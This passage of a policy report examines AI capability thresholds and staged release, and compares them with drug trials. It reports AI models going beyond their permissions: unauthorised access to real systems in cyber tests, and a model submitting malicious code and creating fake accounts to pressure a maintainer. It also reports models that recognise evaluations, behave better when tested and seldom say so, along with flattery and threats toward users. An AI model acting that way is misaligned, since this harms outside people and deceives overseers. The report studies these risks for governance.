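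Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

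An expectation clause lets a company act before slow-moving benchmarks confirm the change, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy provides for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development only under certain conditions, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Semafor reported that an earlier, stricter version of the policy had committed Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, but that the company dropped this promise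 in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act as well.

OpenAI's threshold concerns cyberattacks. The company rates a model "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks that exploit them without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

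On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model then in development. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that lacked the required controls. It also isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first the company had given any model.

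Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get access first, paying customers would follow within days, and a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities. Reaching the top of OpenAI's scale led to a partial pause, tighter controls and a tiered release within four weeks.

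OpenAI's threshold had more immediate practical effects than Anthropic's, probably because it concerned one identifiable model and a specific kind of attack. Anthropic's concerned the rate of progress across a whole company, which gives managers no single product to restrict. Anthropic has also revised its threshold repeatedly, most recently in July 2026, when it added that AI assistance would not count if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It acknowledges in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both companies wrote their own definitions and decided when they applied, even though the resulting restrictions would fall on them.

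### Fixed and moving thresholds

Companies can plan around a fixed threshold, for example by releasing a model that falls just below it. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) proposes requirements that change with the pace of the industry. The proposal is modeled on Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, regulators can require banks to hold more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy, and less when conditions are calmer. Mehta would apply the same principle to AI that companies use internally, with testing, audits and restrictions on use in place of capital.

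The main measure is "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. Mehta gives the example of a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scores of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach give 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier.

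The amount of testing also affects the requirements. In the example, testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the company or have limited access, so Mehta counts these as only 588 hours, short of the required 1,000. The model also scores too low on a measure of how reliably it behaves under pressure. The company may not give the agent more users or tools until after an independent evaluation.

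To adjust these requirements over time, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. It would track growth in the leading companies' combined compute-at-risk, results of dangerous-capability tests, and trends in benchmark scores. The comparison period would run from weeks to a few quarters, rather than the years of a credit cycle. If the index rose, the regulator would have to respond publicly and explain its decision, but the rules would not tighten automatically.

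One weakness of Mehta's index is that it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, and reach relative to the most widely deployed. If every company made its models twice as autonomous, their scores would not change. A model's score would even fall when a rival released a more autonomous one, although the first model would be just as dangerous. The capability tests and benchmarks might reveal the increase in autonomy, but the tests rely on thresholds declared in advance, which the moving thresholds were supposed to improve on.

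The case for relaxing rules in quiet periods is also less clear for AI than for banking, because a slowdown in progress does not remove the dangerous abilities that models already have. Mehta favours relaxing them partly because rules that visibly relax may be more likely to survive a change of government. Mehta also acknowledges that an AI company has no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, and that no central bank could rescue the system if the safeguards failed. The bank analogy is more convincing for controlling the speed of progress than for controlling the level of danger, so a regulator could use a moving threshold for speed and a fixed one for dangerous abilities. Mehta's proposal partly allows for this, since a dangerous test result can tighten controls at once.

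### False alarms, missed dangers and who sets the number

The right threshold depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose that holding back a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 60. Holding a model back is then better whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 61, or about 1.6%. More than 98% of the models held back at that probability would be safe, but the threshold would still be right. A regulator with such a threshold needs quick ways to investigate and clear models, because companies and the public will lose patience with frequent long delays.

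OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out a "Critical" rating follows this logic, and further tests of Astra confirmed the concern. But caution can also reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own security flaws. Tiered access for trusted defenders reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

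Missed dangers are harder to count, but there was a clear case in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests for which the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards. OpenAI had not yet rated any model "Critical", its highest threshold, so serious harm occurred before that threshold had any effect. A capability threshold has to take account of the conditions in which people run the model. Measurements can also come too late. Zinner found that Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and admitted in a revised version in November that this had already happened.

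Setting a threshold requires technical knowledge, much of which the companies hold. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan points out that the plan never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. CAISI would also develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could become an industry regime in practice. Khan would let companies contribute expertise, but would require that the methods be published and validated by independent experts, and that the public body decide the final wording.

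The AI Futures Project warns that government control could let officials use subjective risk estimates to punish a company they disliked, whereas a compute limit would apply equally to all. As a safeguard, a legislature could decide how much harm to tolerate and state the law's purpose, while a named expert body decided how to measure that harm and updated the measure at scheduled reviews. Weil and colleagues recommend purpose clauses and reviews of this kind, partly to stop an agency from extending a law to systems that legislators never meant to cover.

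A threshold also needs a rule for late evidence. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Models would therefore be more likely to be released before their evaluation was finished when the evaluators were busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would give the evaluators more time without letting them delay a release indefinitely.

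## Releasing AI in stages and what each stage can detect

Software companies have long released updates in stages, and drug companies test medicines on successively larger groups of patients. AI has no standard sequence of stages, but a full one would run from tests inside the company to general release.

| Stage | People exposed | Evidence that opens the next gate | Grounds for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
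| Internal tests | Nobody outside the company, unless the model gets out of the test environment | Dangerous abilities below the threshold, or safeguards that testers fail to break | Any contact with outside systems, or an unexpected dangerous ability |
| Limited internal use | Selected staff, and everyone who relies on the systems they run | Logs of real work without unauthorised actions, and monitoring that catches deliberate test faults | Attempts to evade monitoring or to gain access without permission |
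| Selected outside users | Vetted organisations and their customers | Partners' reports, and failed attacks by hired testers | Misuse by a partner, stolen login details, or a way round the safeguards |
| Capped public access | Thousands to millions of people whom nobody has vetted | A rate of harm below a set limit that stays there as numbers grow | A rate above the limit, or a single severe harm |
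| General release | Everyone, including people who never use the model | No further gate, but continued monitoring | A new method of attack, or a slow harm that becomes visible |

Internal tests can put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

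The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026 while testing Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt did no real-world harm. Before giving any outsider access, a developer still needs a rollback plan that includes a way to cut connections, stop every copy of the model and warn anyone it has reached.

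Limited internal use shows how a model behaves on real work, which is longer and messier than a test. The company's own systems, including the models it is training, are the first at risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, and Anthropic has since held a frontier model back at this stage. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. An engineer can switch off a model in minutes, but a full rollback also requires someone to find and check the code it wrote, which may already be running in other systems.

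When a developer releases a model to selected outside users, it relies on contracts and a list of approved customers. Amazon's cloud business offered Claude Mythos Preview on these terms in April 2026, only to listed organisations and only through one US region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Partners bring tasks that the developer's own staff would not have thought of, and the developer can closely monitor how they use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default to monitor safety. The same page says that an earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Customers can therefore lose access to a hosted model quickly.

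Government testers can add independent evidence before release, but a company may be free to refuse them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Capped public access brings in people who use a system in ways the developer did not plan for. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list. Within days, some found that it could declare its love for them or threaten them in long conversations. Microsoft, which had not fully foreseen such long conversations, capped them at five exchanges, then gradually raised the cap as it made changes. The waiting list limited how many people encountered the problem, and shortening conversations let Microsoft respond without withdrawing the product.

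### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A failure outside AI shows how much damage a small first stage can prevent. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells software that runs deep inside customers' operating systems to detect attacks. Early on 19 July 2024, it sent a new configuration file to every Windows computer online and running a recent version of the software. The file made the software look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, which crashed Windows.

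CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The company already released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent configuration files to everyone at once, because the files had to keep up with new attacks and only supplied data to a program that had passed its tests. Earlier files had never used the 21st item, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed for months. An automatic checker, which had a fault of its own, approved the new file.

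A trial on 1,000 computers would have revealed the problem within minutes, and an hour's delay would have left customers only slightly less protected. CrowdStrike now sends these files to successive groups of computers, starting with a small one, and checks the results before continuing. It also lets customers control when they receive the files. It has added the missing check on the number of inputs and hired outside firms to review its code and release process.

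Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers. Machines that crashed during startup often could not download the correction, so technicians had to fix many by hand. A rollback plan for AI is incomplete in the same way if it covers only the model and not what the model has already done.

This fault was unusually easy to catch because it appeared immediately on almost every machine that received the file. Many of the harms people fear from AI are much rarer.

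### What a clean trial proves

Suppose each session with a model independently has the same probability *p* of causing a particular harm. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% if *p* is higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* sessions without harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

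If 10,000 users have 30 sessions each in a trial and none of these 300,000 sessions causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000 sessions. A service with 100 million sessions a day could therefore still cause 1,000 harms a day. To show with the same confidence that it would cause no more than one a day, the developer would need 300 million sessions without harm, 1,000 times as many as in the trial.

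The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound may also be too low if the developer misses some harms or if sessions are not independent. For example, people prone to delusions may be at risk in every conversation, so 30 sessions with one user reveal less than single sessions with 30 users.

| What is true of the 300,000 clean sessions | Upper bound on the harm rate | Possible harms a day in 100 million sessions |
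|---|---|---|
| Sessions are independent and the developer notices every harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| The developer notices only one harm in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Each user's 30 sessions would all turn out the same way | About 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 |

The rule also limits how quickly the stages can grow. If a stage of *n* sessions is clean and the next has ten times as many, the next stage could still result in about 30 harms on average (10*n* × 3/*n*), whatever the size of *n*. Tenfold steps may be acceptable when the harm is a rude answer or a faulty spreadsheet. If even one occurrence would be intolerable, no series of clean stages is enough, and the developer needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

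Where some harm is tolerable, the developer must choose how many cases should trigger a rollback. If the limit is one harm per 100,000 sessions, a model exactly at the limit would cause three harms in 300,000 sessions on average. It would cause seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable trigger. But a model that causes harm at twice the limit would still stay below seven about 61% of the time. A trial of this size can detect a very harmful model but will often miss one that is moderately over the limit.

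Detecting frequent problems takes far fewer trials. Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of AISI's test in about a fifth of the runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. This is a good reason to begin with small stages, as long as nobody takes the absence of problems in a small stage as proof of safety at full scale.

### What small stages miss

A harm that occurs once in a million sessions has only a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 300,000 sessions. Larger trials make such rare harms easier to detect, but they help much less with delayed harms. If a chatbot weakens its users' skills or makes them dependent on it over a year, a month-long trial will not show this, however many people take part. The developer has to follow the early users for longer or accept that general release will come before it knows whether the chatbot causes these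 harms.

Harms that appear only at scale can grow much faster than the number of users. If a harm arises when two users' AI agents interact, the opportunities for it grow with the number of possible pairs. Ten thousand agents make about 50 million pairs. One hundred million agents make about 5 quadrillion, so a 10,000-fold increase in agents gives a 100-million-fold increase in pairs. A developer could simulate many agents together, but the simulation would have to resemble the world they will be deployed in.

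Abilities may also change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. A release that reveals no problems is therefore weaker evidence about the model's successor than about the same model with more users.

Determined attackers also break the assumptions, because they search for the one request that defeats a safeguard rather than drawing sessions at random. Once they find it, they can repeat and share it. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is such an attacker. A trial of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of including none, whereas 100 million users would include about 1,000. Vetting trial users lowers the number further, which protects the public during that stage but makes the results less informative about the next. Developers can pay expert testers to attack the model, but outsiders will usually have more time and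 ideas.

A trial also misses problems that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's tests had gone well, and users in a small comparison had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead. It began restoring the earlier version three days after the release. A larger trial might only have strengthened the case for release, because the company was measuring users' approval and users liked the flattery.

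### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way during a trial as it will afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may try to appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. The ability to recognise tests is usually called *evaluation awareness*.

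AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have considered this without believing it, and neither would prove that it changed its behaviour. An internal Anthropic audit came closer to measuring a change in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that auditors with tools for reading the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

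Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of tests and decreased when they raised it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a similar result on Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task measured the behaviour of AI agents. The same sentence had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was artificial.

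A developer cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but disclosed this more often.

Test awareness can greatly reduce how much evidence a set of tests provides. Suppose a developer ran 300,000 clean tests on a model that suspected it was being tested in 96% of them. If only the other 4% showed its normal behaviour, the developer would have 12,000 useful results, and the upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. This count is pessimistic, since many models probably behave the same whether or not they suspect a test.

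Limited real use can help show whether test results are reliable. If a model misbehaves more often in its first weeks of real work than it did in similar tests, the test results were misleading, and the developer has grounds to go back a stage. This comparison works only if monitoring in real use can detect the misbehaviour. A model that suspects it is always being tested might also behave well throughout a small, closely watched release, so the developer should keep comparing its behaviour with the test results as access widens.

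### Restricted releases from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI brought staged release to language models in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The stages increased the size of the model rather than the number of users, since anyone could download each version.

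By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not monitor how people used their copies of the model. It also could not control the release timetable alone, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own version of the full-size model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From 2020 it offered access through an online service and admitted users from a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. This let the company limit the number of users, observe use and cut off abusers. It released the image generator DALL·E 2 the same way in 2022. A few hundred people had access in April. OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 a week in May, started inviting a million people in July, and opened the service to everyone in September.

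Restricted access served another purpose in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, summarised Anthropic's explanation that the model was good enough at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

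In drug trials and most software releases, a limited stage produces evidence about the product. Here it also gave defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws they repair before attackers have a similar model, so the number of flaws they find doesn't fully measure success.

Anthropic has since turned a temporary stage into lasting tiers. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit what it does in risky areas. Tiers let most people benefit without waiting until the dangerous abilities are safe to share. But evidence from one tier transfers poorly to the other. For example, cyberdefenders' legitimate use of Mythos does not show whether Fable's safeguards will stop a criminal.

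Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model at the top of its index in October 2026, while the public still had no access. Outsiders could learn how capable the model was from benchmark scores, but few could look for harms.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed some launches so that it could first improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. The company had found them "not yet at the standard" it believed more capable models required. CyberScoop's headline describes a six-week delay to the latest model, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that delay separately, as a postponement of training for the next model.

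The pause on releases is a safety gate because it ends when classifiers improve rather than on a set date. As with its thresholds, Anthropic decides when the pause ends. Outsiders could check that decision only if they knew the required standard and could see how the classifiers performed against it.

### Open weights have no rollback

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls described above. People can copy the files, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove safeguards. The developer cannot count sessions, enforce a cap or block a user. It can delete the original download page and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete their copy of the old version.

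Even when a developer shares a model's weights only with approved users, the weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files online for anyone to download. When a company hosts the model itself, approved customers receive only a login, which the company can cancel if they abuse it.

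A developer that wants to publish weights can still begin with a hosted version and collect evidence from limited and then wider use. Publication is then the last stage, and it needs stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. That evidence should include tests in which experts retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has to assume that someone will. Publication also has benefits over hosting, since outside researchers can study the weights directly and users do not depend on the company to keep the model available.

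Open models also limit how much time defenders can gain from a staged release of a closed model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays this short, a company that restricts a model because of its cyber abilities can expect similar abilities to be available for download within about half a year. Defenders would have that long to find software flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them.

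## What phased trials and early approval have shown in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of introducing products to people in stages when nobody can fully predict their harms. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then in three phases of human trials. If the results are good enough, it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

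The Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, give the typical number of participants in each phase. The FDA says Phase 3 provides most of the safety data, because its trials are large and long enough to reveal side effects that earlier trials miss. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each phase between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | People | Main question | Share that pass | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
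|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | Is the drug safe enough to go on, and how much of it reaches the blood? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Up to 100 patients | Does it work, and at what dose? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 30,000 patients | How does it compare with a placebo or existing drugs, and what side effects did smaller trials miss? | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | Nobody new | Does the evidence justify approval? | 92% | 67 |

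*Clinical development rates are falling*, from pharmaphorum, reports an overall success rate of 6.7%, down from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report*, found that industry-wide success rates did not change in the latest year, although development took as long as at any time in the past decade.

About 93% of drugs that fail do so before Phase 3, so thousands of patients never take them. Companies abandon some of these drugs for commercial reasons, such as a rival's better product, but *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology.

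### TGN1412 and the first dose

In March 2006 a research unit in London gave people the antibody TGN1412 for the first time. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Staff gave six volunteers the drug and two a placebo, dosing them 10 minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes all six men on the drug had a violent immune reaction, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill. They survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

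The men in the TGN1412 trial received a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated (Attarwala, 2010), but human immune cells reacted to the drug far more strongly than monkeys' did. The trial was small, but it was hardly staged, because the last man received his infusion only 70 minutes after the first. If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, they would have seen the first man's reaction before giving the drug to anyone else.

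An official inquiry made 22 recommendations, and TeGenero became insolvent, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued new rules in 2007 and revised them after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. The current version is EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). In trials on healthy volunteers, it generally calls for:

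- a starting dose below the one that researchers expect to have a therapeutic effect, and not merely below the one that harmed animals;
- one person to receive the drug first in each group, followed by a period of observation;
- a review of each group's results before the next group starts;
- an immediate stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

A trial plan can let researchers lengthen the review between groups if worrying data appear, but they need to submit a formal amendment to shorten the review.

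These precautions work best against harms that appear quickly. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks and showed no sign of liver damage. In the next trial, a patient fell ill in the 13th week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but severe liver damage continued to appear. Five patients died and two survived only with liver transplants. A larger pilot of the same length would probably have missed the damage too.

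### RotaShield and the size of a trial

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had found five cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so the FDA licensed the vaccine with a warning in its leaflet, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring.

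By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception after about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose. But voluntary reports miss many cases, and early data from Minnesota and a Californian health network also suggested a raised risk. CDC recommended suspending the vaccine without waiting for proof, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

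CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives a final estimate of one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield before it was licensed. At that risk, there was a 25% to 50% chance that the trials would produce no extra cases, and one or two would have been hard to distinguish from the cases that occur anyway.

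The makers of the next vaccine, RotaTeq, therefore ran a trial with about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains the design. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and an independent board could recommend stopping the trial if cases in the vaccinated group passed a preset limit. In simulations, cases reached the limit 85% to 91% of the time if the vaccine was as risky as RotaShield, and 6% of the time if it was harmless.

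RotaTeq passed its trial, but *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* notes that later studies in several countries found about one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants given RotaTeq or a competing vaccine. A trial ten times larger than RotaShield's could rule out a risk like RotaShield's, but not one roughly ten times smaller. Governments accepted the remaining risk because the vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause.

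After RotaShield was withdrawn, new vaccines took another eight years to reach the market, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide, or roughly 1 in 200 children born. In a poor country, RotaShield could have prevented many more deaths than it caused, even if every extra bowel obstruction had been fatal and the vaccine had worked much less well than in its trials. The American decision may have been right for infants in the United States but wrong for most infants elsewhere.

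### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also let some drugs for serious conditions with few treatments reach patients before the usual evidence is complete. It created this route, called accelerated approval, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. A company has to show that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

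*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Government inspectors found in 2022 that confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 drugs, 35 of which were behind their original schedule. If the two counts cover the same approvals, about one in eight of the 278 had ended in some other way, mainly withdrawal.

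Regulators sometimes grant full approval without proof of a benefit that patients would notice. Many cancer drugs win early approval because they delay the growth of tumours. Of the drugs that received early approval on this basis between 2013 and 2017 and later received full approval, a third had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality.

Accelerated approval, unlike a trial phase, does not cap the number of patients. Three cancer drugs lost their accelerated approvals after failed trials. Before that, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of these drugs instead of standard care, according to RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal*.

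Selling a drug can also make it harder to find out whether it works. Patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The company earns money from the drug whether or not the trial finishes, and a bad result could end those sales.

The FDA has also found it hard to refuse or restrict treatments. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it raised levels of a muscle protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to be likely to benefit, but in trials the drug produced less than 1%. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells it. Another Sarepta treatment for the disease, Elevidys, failed to meet the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave it full approval anyway and extended early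 approval to patients who could no longer walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded a halt to shipments, then partly reversed this when families protested.

### The 2022 reform

In late 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

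Contested withdrawals seem to have become somewhat faster, though the evidence is weak. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 30 months after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. Under the new procedure, the cancer drug Pepaxto was withdrawn within seven months of the FDA's proposal. But manufacturers have contested only three withdrawals in the programme's history, and one of the two under the old rules took 11 months.

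Withdrawals of cancer approvals rose from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then, although the FDA had begun removing unproven uses before the new law. The average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the FDA approved the drugs, these figures overstate the fall, because the recent approvals that will take longest to withdraw are not yet counted.

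Accelerated approval still does not expire under the law, so if a company's trial is late, the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. In the European Union, by contrast, conditional approvals last one year and the company has to apply to renew them. This is a sunset clause, a provision that makes a rule or permission lapse on a set date unless it is renewed. It forces the regulator to make a decision each year, but doesn't guarantee that the decision will be strict.

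Despite its problems, the programme has brought some very effective drugs to patients sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The people they interviewed expected drugs with a large effect on the surrogate endpoint to do well, and were wary of companies that turned to accelerated approval after failing to qualify for full approval. Releasing a product before verifying it fully therefore seems defensible when the early evidence is strong and the confirming study has already started, but it works badly as a second chance for a product that has failed the ordinary test.

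### The cost of slow approval

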